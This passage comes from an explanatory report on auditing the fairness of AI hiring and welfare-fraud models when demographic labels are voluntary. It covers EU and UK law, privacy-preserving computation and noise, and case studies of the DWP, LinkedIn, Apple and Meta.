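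Repeated audits can measure change more precisely because many of the disclosers are the same people each time. Suppose that a new version of the model selects 18% of the small group's 1,200 disclosers, down from 20%. If the auditor treats the two audits as separate samples, the estimated drop is 2 percentage points, plus or minus 3.1. But if the auditor matches the records and finds that 42 people are no longer selected and 18 are newly selected, the margin shrinks to plus or minus 1.3, because everyone whose decision stayed the same cancels out. To find out whether the gap between the groups changed, the auditor does the same for the comparison group and subtracts one group's change from the other's. Matching works only if the auditor may keep each person's label from one audit to the next.

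## What do law and privacy protection allow the auditor to see?

In the European Union, two laws largely determine whether an organisation may collect a person's demographic label and whether it may keep that label from one audit to the next. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of information about identifiable people, and the AI Act sets rules for organisations that build or use AI systems. Legislators amended the AI Act in July 2026, so some papers on fairness audits from earlier that year describe rules that have since changed.

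### When consent counts

The GDPR bars organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Processing includes collecting, storing and analysing. Age and gender are personal data but not special categories, so audits by age or gender face fewer legal obstacles.

Explicit consent is one exception, and it seems to suit voluntary labels. But consent is valid only if people are free to refuse, and job applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they do. *Co-designing for Compliance* cites guidance from the European Data Protection Board, an EU body responsible for how the GDPR is applied, and concludes that employers generally cannot rely on applicants' consent to collect such data for a fairness audit. The case is less clear for the invented platform, which does not employ its users,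 though they may depend on its list to reach recruiters.

The paper proposes that an independent third party collect demographic data from applicants who consent. The third party would ask only after applicants know the result and would use the answers only for the audit. The employer would take no part in the collection. The paper leaves open who could act as the third party and who would supervise it.

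### Does the AI Act cover a model already in use?

The AI Act offers a way to process special-category data without relying on consent. It distinguishes providers, which develop AI systems, from deployers, which use them, and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including those used in hiring. Article 10(5) originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special-category data to detect and correct bias.

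Two 2026 papers with two authors in common differ on the scope of Article 10(5). He et al. treat it as permission for fairness audits, including audits after deployment, while *Co-designing for Compliance* says it applied only before a system went on the market. The wording favours the narrower reading. The article referred to duties concerning the data for training, validating and testing a system, and the Act defines testing data as data for checking a system "before its placing on the market or putting into service", as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. But the Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, and *Co-designing for Compliance* says this includes checking for discrimination. Providers therefore had a duty to monitor without clear permission to use the data they might need.

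The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026. It deleted Article 10(5) and moved the permission to a new Article 4a, which has two parts.

| Who may process the data | For what purpose | Limited to training, validation and testing data? |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Detecting and correcting bias under the Act's rules on datasets | Apparently yes |
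| Deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of all other systems | Detecting and correcting bias likely to harm health or safety, affect fundamental rights or cause unlawful discrimination | The text does not say so |

The second part probably covers audits of a model in use. Deployers are by definition organisations that use a system, so a permission that ended at release would help them little. The regulation's preamble also mentions bias that results from deployers' own actions. However, according to the preamble, the wider permission has the same limitations as the old one, and the regulation never explicitly mentions audits after deployment. *Co-designing for Compliance* predicted that the Omnibus would leave such audits out, but it discussed the proposal, not the adopted text.

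If this reading is right, an employer that uses a high-risk hiring tool has broader permission than the company that made it. The hypothetical platform both built its model and uses it, so it could fall under both parts.

The same conditions apply to everyone who relies on Article 4a. The organisation must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. It must restrict access, protect the labels with measures such as pseudonymisation, and record why it needed them. No other party may receive or access the labels, so an outside auditor may have to work with group totals. The organisation must also delete the labels once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. A company that closes a gap may therefore have to delete the labels it would need to check whether the gap stays closed.

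Article 4a relies on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, which is separate from consent. But it does not require users to state their group, so the labels are still voluntary and self-selection is still a problem. The article's second part also does not require anyone to look for bias.

Some of the uncertainty may be temporary. The European Commission must publish guidance on post-release monitoring by 2 September 2027, three months before the main duties for high-risk hiring systems take effect. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked legislators to define the scope of the permission clearly, according to the National Law Review. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported that a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still going through the legislative process in July.

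### Britain and New York City

In Britain, the Data Protection Act 2018 addresses this kind of monitoring more directly. It allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation without consent in order to review equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. They may not use the data to make decisions about particular people, and anyone can tell them in writing to stop using theirs.

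New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor leaves people whose group is unknown out of the calculation but must report how many there were.

That number shows how much data is missing but not in which direction the result might be wrong. If the running example were such an audit, it would report selection rates of 20.0% for group 1 and 27.3% for group 2, a ratio of 0.73, which is below the four-fifths threshold even though the true ratio is 1. The summary would also state that the group of 938,800 people was unknown, but a reader could not tell from this that self-selection had caused the whole gap.

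### Splitting each answer in two

*Co-designing for Compliance* describes a way to calculate group rates without showing the employer anyone's answer. The method uses multi-party computation, a family of cryptographic techniques that let several organisations calculate a result from data they do not show one another.

The recruitment site first sends the applicant to a page run by the third party, using a code in place of the applicant's name. The paper is inconsistent about when this happens. Its legal argument requires the third party to ask for demographic information after the hiring decision, but in the protocol it describes, the site sends applicants to the page as soon as they have applied.

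The third party records the answer as a number, such as 1 or 2 for the two groups, or −1 if the applicant declines. It then draws a random number, adds it to this number and sends the sum to the employer. It keeps the negative of the random number as its own share. The two shares add up to the recorded number.

The table shows this for three applicants. Its numbers wrap around after 99, as hours do on a clock, so −1 becomes 99. Real systems use a much larger range.

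| Answer | Number | Random number | Employer's share | Third party's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 2 | 2 | 61 | 63 | 39 |
| Group 1 | 1 | 88 | 89 | 12 |
| Declined | 99 | 15 | 14 | 85 |

In the first row, 63 + 39 = 102, which wraps around to 2. The employer learns nothing from the 63 alone, because every answer is equally consistent with it. The employer also receives a share for the applicant who declined, so it cannot tell who disclosed.

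The third party then deletes the original answer and the random number. Applicants must trust it to delete them, because it has briefly seen both. If the applicant's own browser split the answer, nobody else would need to see it.

To calculate a selection rate, the employer and the third party run a joint program on their shares. For each applicant, the program tests whether the hidden number matches the group, without showing the result to either side. It adds up the matches among selected applicants and among all applicants, ignores the dummy values, and divides the first total by the second:

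selection rate of group a = Σ Ŷᵢ 1(Gᵢ = a) ÷ Σ 1(Gᵢ = a),

where Gᵢ is the hidden number. Only this rate and other group-level results come out. The same method works for combinations of attributes, because the program can multiply the matches for, say, gender and disability.

The guarantee assumes that both sides follow the protocol and do not collude. If they combined their shares, they could recover every answer. An employer that chooses and pays the third party therefore weakens the protection, even if the cryptography is sound.

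### The trial at InfoJobs

Employees of the Spanish job site InfoJobs who co-wrote the paper built a version of the system and connected it to the company's data. It processed 1,778,532 applications from 687,638 candidates for 8,429 job offers, all from the first half of 2024. The run took about 46 minutes. In a separate test on artificial data, the protocol's results matched an ordinary calculation to within about a billionth.

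The trial showed that the computation is fast enough for regular monitoring. It did not test whether applicants would trust the third party, because the company simulated that party internally by storing the two sets of shares separately. The trial used only age and gender, which candidates could already state on the site, and so avoided both special-category data and a new request for consent.

A data scientist took about five months to build the system, mostly joining company databases, calculating the measures in advance and designing the dashboard. Users had more difficulty interpreting the results than the developers had computing them. In the paper's example, women made up 39.4% of the applicants for one job, below the site's average of 43.3% but above the 35.1% average for similar jobs.

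The dashboard reports results for each job offer separately, which would rarely be useful for attributes that few people disclose. Offers in the trial averaged 211 applications, so if 6% of applicants disclosed their ethnicity, an average offer would have about 13 labels across all ethnic groups.

### Weighting when nobody may know who disclosed

Hiding who disclosed their demographics protects applicants, but it also removes information the auditor needs to correct for self-selection. Modeling the probability of disclosure requires both the application records and knowledge of who disclosed. The employer has the records and the third party knows who disclosed, but neither has both, so individual weights must be calculated within the secure computation.

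*Co-designing for Compliance* notes in an appendix that secure weighted sums can do this. Post-stratification is the easiest method to add, because the program only needs to count the disclosers in each cell, such as frequent users or rare users. A disclosure model with many columns would take more computation, and if it fitted badly, the auditor could not look at individual cases to find out why.

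The auditor must also decide in advance which warning signs the program should report. In the running example, selected users disclosed slightly more often than the others, which was a sign of trouble. An employer using this protocol would not see that difference unless the program released it. A follow-up survey of non-disclosers would be even harder, because the third party would have to choose and contact them itself to keep the employer from learning who they are.

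### Adding noise to the totals

Secure computation hides the inputs, but the results can still reveal them. If an employer hires one person for a job and the audit reports that one member of group 2 was hired, the employer learns that person's group. Frequent reports carry a similar risk. If one new applicant appears between two reports, the change in the totals may reveal that applicant's answer.

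Differential privacy limits this risk by adding random noise. It guarantees that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is called the privacy budget. A budget of 0.5 allows a factor of 1.65, and a budget of 0.05 allows a factor of 1.05. A smaller budget gives stronger protection but requires more noise.

A common method adds noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. If each person appears in only one of the published counts, the standard deviation of the noise in each count is

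√2 ÷ ε.

This is about 3 people for a budget of 0.5 and 28 for a budget of 0.05, regardless of how many people are counted. Noise that hardly matters in a large group can therefore overwhelm a small one. The table shows the effect on the group of 20,000 users with 1,200 labels, assuming the platform publishes only the two counts needed to calculate each rate. The margins include sampling error and privacy noise.

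| Group rate | Labels | No noise | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate of 20% | 1,200 | ± 2.3 points | ± 2.3 points | ± 4.4 points |
| True positive rate of 70% | 60 | ± 11.6 points | ± 13.6 points | No usable estimate |

An auditor who knows ε can widen the intervals by adding the variance of the noise to the sampling variance, so the organisation should publish ε with the results. The budgets of repeated reports add up. Twelve monthly reports with a budget of 0.5 each have a combined budget of up to 6, which guarantees very little privacy for someone whose data appears in all of them.

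In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) tested how such noise affects an audit. They trained one model to predict whether people on parole in the US state of Georgia would reoffend, and another to predict which low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They then added noise to the counts of correct and incorrect decisions for each racial group. They conclude that audits are reliable with 1,000 people if ε is at least about 0.5, and with more than 5,000 people even if ε is 0.05.

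"Reliable" here means that an auditor is unlikely to misjudge whether there is a gap or which group it affects. The size of the gap was much less certain. With 1,000 people, a budget of 0.5 and a large racial gap, only 41% of the estimates for the parole model and 8% for the insurance model fell within the 95% interval from the full audit data. Small samples were probably the main reason, since even without noise, only 20% of estimates from about 2,000 people in the insurance data fell within the interval.

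Samples of this size can also show the wrong group as disadvantaged. When the true gap was 7 percentage points, this happened in more than 10% of noise-free random samples of 1,000 people and 25% of those of 500. Voluntary samples could be less reliable because they aren't random. Privacy law encourages organisations to share as little data as possible, but sharing too little may mislead the auditor.

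Zaccour and colleagues also tested synthetic data, artificial records that imitate the statistical patterns of real data. When the real data showed a gap between groups, the gap in the synthetic data was smaller, and data from one of the four generators made the groups appear equally treated whether or not they were. Article 4a requires an organisation to show that synthetic data cannot replace real labels, and these results could help it do so.

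### Adding noise to each answer

Adding noise to the totals still requires somebody to hold the true answers or shares of them. Randomised response avoids this by adding noise before the answer leaves the user's device. *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data* (Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2020) applies this old survey technique to group labels. Suppose the question is whether a user belongs to a particular group, and the user's device reverses the answer with 25% probability. Nobody who sees the recorded answer can be sure it is true. The device is three times as likely to report the true answer as the false one, so e^ε = 3 and ε is about 1.1.

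The auditor can correct for the reversals in the same way as for a proxy's known error rates. If a share p of the disclosers belong to the group, the expected share of recorded "yes" answers is

q = 0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

The auditor therefore estimates p as twice the recorded share minus 0.5. Doubling a number quadruples its variance, so with n answers the variance of the estimate is

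4q(1 − q) ÷ n = (p(1 − p) + 0.75) ÷ n.

Without the reversals, it would be p(1 − p) ÷ n. Dividing one by the other gives the cost of the noise:

variance ratio = 1 + 0.75 ÷ (p(1 − p)).

| Group's share of disclosers | Variance ratio | What 60,000 noisy answers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 15,000 true answers |
| 20% | 5.7 | 10,500 |
| 10% | 9.3 | 6,400 |
| 2% | 39 | 1,500 |

The ratio reaches its minimum of four only when the group makes up half of the disclosers. It is much higher for small groups because most of their recorded "yes" answers come from nonmembers whose answers were reversed. When a group makes up 2% of the disclosers, only about 6% of the people recorded as members belong to it.

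The loss is similar for group rates. With 60,000 disclosers and a selection rate of 20% in every group, the margin of error for group 2's selection rate grows from 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points. For the group that makes up 2% of disclosers, it grows from 2.3 to about 14 points, which is too wide to be useful for most audits of that group.

Adding noise to the totals distorts the counts far less than randomised response does for the same ε. At ε = 1.1, it would change the count of the 2% group by about 1.3 people, compared with 212. The advantage of randomised response is that users do not have to trust anyone with their true answers.

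An auditor who ignores the reversals will underestimate any gap. If group 1 makes up 80% of the disclosers and group 2 the rest, a true gap of 7.5 points shrinks to about 2.6 points in the recorded data. Mozannar and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the recorded gap is zero exactly when the true gap is zero, as long as the model does not use the noisy labels to make its decisions. The auditor can therefore use the recorded data to tell whether a gap exists among the disclosers, but must correct for the reversals to find its size.

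Randomised response could still be worthwhile if it persuaded reluctant people to answer. Unlike selection bias, its noise shrinks as more people answer. But it is unclear how many people it would persuade. The survey of job seekers by He and colleagues offered encryption and split storage, but not random reversal of answers.

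## What have audits of deployed systems found with voluntary labels?

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) and LinkedIn have both explained publicly why they did not rely on voluntary labels alone. The DWP set its labels aside because too few of the people flagged by its fraud model had provided demographic details. LinkedIn doubted that it could correct its survey for self-selection, so it combined the answers with a proxy for race. Neither account includes a measured difference between racial groups in a real model's decisions.

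### A fraud model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can request an advance while they wait for their first regular payment, and they repay it later. Since 2021 the DWP has used a machine-learning model to estimate the risk that a request is fraudulent. If the estimate is high, the model refers the request to an employee, who approves or declines it, so being selected by the model is a burden.

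*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is DWP's fairness assessment for the year to March 2025. Everyone who claims Universal Credit sees a set of optional equality questions, so the department had voluntary labels. But it analyses a characteristic only if at least 70% of people have given a usable answer, and "prefer not to say" does not count as usable. The response rate among claimants whom the model had flagged as high risk was below 70%, so DWP used none of the answers. It did not publish the rate.

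The department tested only one of the nine protected characteristics in British equality law: age, which it knew from claimants' dates of birth. It also compared claimants by nationality, reported illness and whether they were claiming as a couple, but warned that these could not stand in for protected characteristics. For example, a reported illness may not meet the legal definition of disability, and a couple may not be married.

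The DWP calculated two ratios for each group. One compares selection rates, the share of requests that the model referred. The other compares precision, the share of referrals that turned out to be correct. If a claimant had made several requests, the analysts picked one at random so that nobody counted twice.

| Group | Compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of correct referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
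| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every ratio except the 0.97 differs significantly from 1. The DWP calls a difference "notable" if the ratio is below 0.80 or above 1.25, a version of the four-fifths rule.

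The most striking figure is the 49.24 for people aged 66 and over. The DWP advises caution because this group supplied only 0.1% of the observations, but a better reason is that these claimants are unusual. They are in the data only because they qualified through a partner or moved to Universal Credit from the older tax credits, so they may not resemble other people of their age. Sampling error is probably not the main problem. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model profiles around a million people a year, so 0.1% would be about 1,000 people, enough to measure a referral rate to within about 3 percentage points.

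In the assessment, the DWP published ratios of referral rates but not the rates themselves. No referral rate can exceed 100%, so if the oldest group's rate is 49.24 times that of people aged 35 to 44, the model refers at most about 2% of that age group. For people aged 55 to 65, the limit is about 5.7%.

### How the department read its results

The DWP considers a result good when the two ratios are consistent. If the model refers a group more often, and a larger share of those referrals are correct, it is probably responding to a real difference in fraud. The results passed this test for the two youngest groups, couples and people who reported an illness. They failed it for non-UK nationals and everyone aged 45 or over, and the DWP wrote that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect".

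The test checks only whether the ratios are on the same side of 1, so some of its results are odd. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, even though the model violates predictive parity for them by a large margin. A referred couple is only about a quarter as likely as a referred single claimant to have made a request that the employee declines. Non-UK nationals fail even though the model comes close to predictive parity for them.

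Despite equal precision, non-UK nationals carry a greater burden than UK nationals. They are 2.27 times as likely to face a referral, and about the same share of referrals are wrong in both groups. They are therefore at least 2.27 times as likely to have the model refer a request that an employee then approves. The harm to the typical claimant in this position is small, because the median delay was one day. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases took, and people ask for an advance because they need money quickly.

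"Correct" also only means that an employee declined to pay. To keep the model from influencing that decision, the DWP doesn't show employees a risk score or tell them that the model made the referral, and it also sends them requests from a control group. These precautions would not remove a prejudice that employees already had. If employees were more suspicious of foreign claimants, the model's referrals of foreign claimants would look more accurate than they were.

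### Does a 70% response rate protect the result?

A minimum response rate is easy to apply, but it does not measure self-selection. Suppose the model flags 20% of a group, and that 50% of the flagged members and 75% of the others answer the equality questions. The group's overall response rate is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 75% = 70%,

which just meets the standard. But flagged members make up 10 of every 70 who answer, so the group's flagged rate appears to be 14.3% instead of 20%.

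The overall response rate is even less informative when flags are rare, as they are in the DWP's model. If the model flagged 2% of a group, and none of the flagged people answered while 75% of the unflagged people did, the group's response rate would be 73.5%. The audit would go ahead and find that the model had flagged nobody in the group.

The DWP avoided this problem by applying its threshold to flagged claimants separately. This rule is much better and would have rejected both examples, but it does not guarantee an accurate flag rate. If 70% of a group's flagged members and 95% of its other members answered, a true flag rate of 20% would appear as 15.6%. The department also checked the response rate only for flagged claimants as a whole, which could hide a much lower response rate in one ethnic group.

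The rule can also discard useful data. When flags are rare, the measured ratio between two groups' referral rates is roughly the true ratio multiplied by the ratio of their disclosure ratios. If 75% of unflagged people and between 50% and 70% of flagged people answer in each group, self-selection can make the measured ratio wrong by a factor of at most 1.4. A measured ratio of 2 between two ethnic groups would then mean a true ratio between about 1.4 and 2.8, well outside the DWP's range for differences that are not notable. Reporting this range would be more informative than leaving ethnicity out of the audit.

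It is unclear why flagged claimants answered less often. They saw the equality questions when they made their claim, so the model's decision about the advance is unlikely to have put them off. Some may have been fraudsters who filled in as little as they could. If so, honest claimants whom the model flagged might have answered about as often as anyone else, and an audit of wrongful referrals might have been feasible. Even if every claimant had answered, the group recorded for a fraudulent request might be false because, as the DWP points out, fraudsters misrepresent their circumstances.

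### "Minimal concerns" and the critics

The DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination and that it was reasonable to keep using the model. It gave these main reasons: an employee makes every decision, the results were consistent for some groups, delays to honest claimants are short, and the model finds fraud about three times as effectively as random selection. It also promised to retrain the model and repeat the analysis to see whether the disparities by age and nationality had shrunk.

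That conclusion is broader than the evidence supports. The department tested one protected characteristic, found large disparities that it could not explain by correct referrals, and had no results for race, sex or disability. An employee's review can stop the model from wrongly denying someone an advance, but it cannot prevent unequal delays or scrutiny, because those result from the referral itself.

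Critics had raised similar concerns before. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* describes an earlier internal analysis, which the campaign group Public Law Project obtained through a freedom of information request. The analysis showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and the department said then that it had no immediate concerns about unfair treatment. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, found that the DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department agreed in response to publish its bias analysis.

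The argument continued after publication. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's evidence to the committee that the DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Amnesty is right that the missing data partly reflect how the department designed its systems. But "untestable" is too strong, because the department could have published ranges from the answers it had, or asked some claimants again.

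Others question whether the model achieves enough to justify the disparities. In the letter *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Schofield (2025), the department's most senior official, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that employees declined. Caroline Selman of Public Law Project told Trendall that this raised doubts about whether the tool was proportionate. Schofield also wrote in the letter that the DWP has no formal programme of random checks to measure what share of advance requests are fraudulent. Without one, it is hard to show that the groups the model refers most often submit more fraudulent requests.

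### What followed in 2026

The DWP had already limited what outsiders could check. Its December 2025 entry in the government's register of algorithms, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, withholds the model's architecture, the scale of its use and any description of how complete or representative its data are. The DWP says these details could help fraudsters. The entry does commit the DWP to retraining the model whenever a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities.

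In April, Trendall reported that the DWP would describe the retraining in an "effectiveness assessment" later in the year. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on that assessment is dated 10 July, and the Public Accounts Committee published the letter on 3 September. The committee had meanwhile criticised departments in general for saying too little about the algorithms they use against fraud. By the committee's count, only 11 records in the register mentioned fraud in February 2026 (Global Government Forum, *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs*).

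One inquiry ended in the DWP's favour. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens living in the UK under the Brexit agreements, investigated reports that the model discriminated by nationality. It closed the inquiry in August with *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). IMA staff had seen classified information from the DWP and were assured that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model", and the IMA concluded that the citizens it protects faced no increased risk of disadvantage.

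This does not contradict the ratio of 2.27. A model can refer foreign nationals more often without using nationality as an input, if other details of their claims differ from those of UK nationals. The IMA is also responsible only for citizens of the EU and a few neighbouring countries, while the DWP's figure covers all non-UK nationals. The disparity could be concentrated among people from elsewhere, but outsiders cannot check because the evidence is secret and the DWP did not break its figure down by nationality.

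IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the DWP was testing another system, which would choose existing Universal Credit claims for review, again with employees making the decisions. If the people it selects also leave the equality questions blank, the 70% rule will prevent an audit by race there too.

### How LinkedIn combined its survey with a proxy

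About 6% of LinkedIn's American members have stated their race or ethnicity in its voluntary survey. Badrinarayanan and colleagues, who developed the company's measurement system, considered two ways of extending these answers to other members. They rejected inferring race from the groups and causes members associate with, because this would have assigned a race to individuals and because such affiliations are unreliable guides. They also considered weighting the survey by each member's probability of disclosing their race or ethnicity, but did not believe the weighted estimates could be made "reliable and robust enough to drive decisions".

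LinkedIn's staff published no test of the weighting, so it is impossible to say how badly it performed. But they doubted the result even though LinkedIn knows its members' jobs, education and activity on the site, and few organisations have better records for predicting who answers a survey. An organisation with poorer records should be cautious too.

The system they built instead uses BISG, the proxy based on surnames and addresses, for most members and the survey answers for the rest. Before using the survey answers, it adds noise by giving each one a 5.3% chance of changing to one of the other five racial categories, which corresponds to an ε of 4.5. It also caps every probability at about 82.5% and moves the excess to the other categories, because a probability of 100% would reveal that a member had answered the survey.

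The fairness team, which holds the race probabilities, and the product team, which holds the model's results, then calculate the group rates together.

1. Each team encrypts its member identifiers with its own secret key, and the other team encrypts them again. The order of the two keys makes no difference, so a member who appears in both datasets ends up with the same code in each, and the teams can match the rows without seeing who is in them.
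2. The product team encrypts the model's results with a method that allows addition without decryption. The fairness team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's race probabilities and adds up the products.
3. The product team decrypts only the totals for each racial group.

The fairness team sees race probabilities during the calculation, but by then the rows are in random order and have no identifiers. Members can opt out of the measurement. In a test, the system joined two datasets of 20 million rows in under an hour.

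If 6% of members have answered the survey, the proxy supplies the probabilities for the other 94%, so the voluntary labels have little effect on the result. This limits the harm from self-selection, but the estimate then has the usual bias of weighting by a proxy. The survey could in principle reveal this bias, but Badrinarayanan and colleagues acknowledge that it is an imperfect standard for checking the proxy because its respondents selected themselves.

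The privacy measures also distort the answers. With two equally large groups, lowering the probability assigned to a known label from 100% to 82.5% would shrink a measured gap among members who disclosed by about 35%. The effect across all members is much smaller because so few have answered. The developers had left correcting for the added noise and finding a sound way to calculate confidence intervals for future work.

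### What LinkedIn published

Badrinarayanan and colleagues give two sample measurements without intervals. One estimates the share of White and Black members in senior jobs, which an earlier LinkedIn study had estimated from the survey alone.

| Source of group labels | White members in senior jobs | Black members in senior jobs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy and survey combined | 23.3% | 21.9% | 1.4 points |
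| Survey alone | 34.6% | 33.4% | 1.2 points |

The two gaps are close, but the rates differ by more than 11 points, which self-selection could explain. If the combined estimates were right and both studies covered the same kind of members, people in senior jobs would be 1.7 to 1.8 times as likely as others to answer the survey, in both groups. The developers warn that the two populations were not alike, so part of the difference in rates may have another cause. The similarity of the gaps also doesn't prove that either is correct, since the survey and the proxy can both be wrong in the same direction.

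The other measurement is of a hypothetical classifier, with estimated false positive rates of 0.121% for White members and 0.126% for Black members. The formula divides the number of false positives by the number of people in the group, instead of by the number whose true outcome was negative, so these are not false positive rates in the usual sense.

LinkedIn has therefore shown that its method can run on its data, but these results do not show whether any of its models treats racial groups differently. Osoba and colleagues call the encrypted measurement "productionized" in the title of their 2026 paper, which suggests that it has since gone from demonstration to regular use.

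### An audit without LinkedIn's help

Outsiders have tested one of the company's products, LinkedIn Talent Search, without any voluntary labels. Recruiters use it to find candidates, and it ranks the people who match a search. Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025), in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, ran 78 searches and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They did not have LinkedIn's permission and used a cheap version of the recruiter account that anyone with a plausible profile can get.

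The researchers inferred gender from first names. To check the labels, two of them classified 5,700 candidates by hand from full names and photographs, and agreed with the automatic label in 95% of cases. Race labels based on names matched the researchers' own judgements only 65.5% of the time with four racial categories, and 72% after they reduced the categories to White and "other". They focused their analysis on gender.

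The audit had a published standard to test against. In 2019, LinkedIn described a rule that it applied to these rankings so that women's share near the top would match their share of all candidates found by the search. If women make up a proportion p of the candidates, the number of women among the first k places must be p × k, rounded up or down. With 30% women, the first 25 places should contain seven or eight. LinkedIn measured the worst-off group's representation with the logarithm of a ratio:

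skew = log(group's share of the top k ÷ group's share of all candidates).

A skew of zero means equal representation. LinkedIn reported that its rule raised the average skew of the worst-off group in the top 100 from −0.259 to −0.011, or from 77% of the expected share to 99%.

Behzad and colleagues found less even results. In nearly every search for which they had most of the candidate list, women were under-represented in the first 25 places, which fill the first page of results. The shortfall had almost disappeared by about the 75th to 100th place, but recruiters start at the top and may never reach the later pages. In the 12 searches with the most complete lists, the skew for women ranged from about −1.5 to 1.5 across different ranks, where −1.5 means they had 22% of their expected share. The researchers also repeated many searches on consecutive days and found that some groups' positions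 were less stable than others', which gives members of the less stable groups less time in view.

Part of the shortfall is consistent with LinkedIn's rule. If women are 30% of the candidates, rounding down permits a ranking with no women in the first three places. But the rule allows a shortfall of less than one person at any rank, so it cannot explain a large shortfall at rank 25. Mistakes in the gender labels are an unlikely explanation, because errors unrelated to rank would make the groups look more alike.

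There are other possible explanations. LinkedIn may have changed its rule since 2019. The cheaper account also hides the names of candidates who are too distant from the searcher's contacts, so the auditors had to leave them out. If women were more common among the hidden candidates at the top, the ranking would look less fair to women than it was. In the most complete searches, fewer than 1% of candidates were hidden, but even a few could affect the results for the first ten places. The auditors also did not know how suitable the candidates were, so they could test only for equal representation, not equal error rates.

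This audit inferred labels for nearly everyone in its data, so self-selection into a survey could not distort its results. However, its method defined gender as binary and measured race poorly.

### Apple and Meta

Apple's check of its digital identity cards, known as IDs in Wallet, relied entirely on volunteers. The Partnership on AI's account describes how Apple collected the data but not what it found. Any result would apply directly only to people who opted in. If users who could not add their card gave up before Apple asked for their demographic data, the sample would also miss many of the failures that the check was meant to find.

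Meta's approach is closer to LinkedIn's. According to Badrinarayanan and colleagues, Meta uses BISG to measure fairness by race across its products and to reduce racial differences in who sees certain advertisements. It also collects encrypted survey answers, and outside organisations help calculate the totals and add noise to them. LinkedIn keeps the whole process in-house and adds noise to each survey answer at the start. Meta's design distorts the totals less, but users must trust the outside organisations not to combine the data they hold.

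Behzad and colleagues cite Meta's result that its estimates of race were at most 85% accurate. This figure measures only the accuracy of the proxy, not how Meta's products treat different groups. Clearer evidence about Meta's advertising came from outside researchers, who showed that Facebook delivered identical job advertisements disproportionately to certain groups, even when the advertiser had not asked for this. Some of these audits took their demographic labels from American voter registration lists. These lists omit unregistered people, but nobody joins them in response to an audit.

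### What each audit could conclude

| Audit | Source of the group labels | What it could establish | What it could not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DWP's advances model | Dates of birth and claim details | Large differences in referrals by age and nationality | Whether referrals differ by race, sex or disability |
| LinkedIn's own system | Names and addresses, with a survey of 6% | That group rates can be calculated under encryption | Whether a real model treats racial groups differently |
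| External audit of LinkedIn | First names | Too few women at the top of many searches | Why, or whether the candidates ranked higher were more suitable |
| Apple's identity cards | Users who opted in | How well the cards worked for those users | Whether the same was true of users who declined |
| Meta's system | Names and addresses, with an encrypted survey | How accurately the proxy estimates race | Whether gaps measured with the proxy are correct |

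The clearest findings came from labels that did not depend on survey responses. The DWP could measure disparity by age because every claimant must give a date of birth, and the external auditors could measure representation because nearly every candidate's first name is visible. For race and disability, where such labels are poor or absent, the organisations had voluntary answers but did not trust them enough to publish a disparity.

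The DWP is well placed to improve on this because it already sends its employees a random sample of low-risk requests, alongside those the model flags, to check how much fraud the model misses. It could ask a random sample of claimants from both groups the equality questions again. Persistent reminders to a few hundred claimants might then produce a usable comparison by race, even if most of the original answers stayed blank.

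## What should the audit report, and when does a gap justify action?

The DWP published ratios without the referral rates behind them, and LinkedIn published group rates without intervals. Such omissions make results hard to judge. Tomar therefore proposes a disclosure standard for audits with incomplete labels, with nine fields that every report should contain. The standard is meant for audits that compare several methods of reducing a gap (mitigations) and recommend one.

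### Nine fields

| Field | What the auditor states |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every mitigation the audit could have recommended |
| 2. Selection rule | How the audit chose among them, how much accuracy it would give up and how it broke ties |
| 3. Identical candidates | Which candidates make the same predictions with the labels available |
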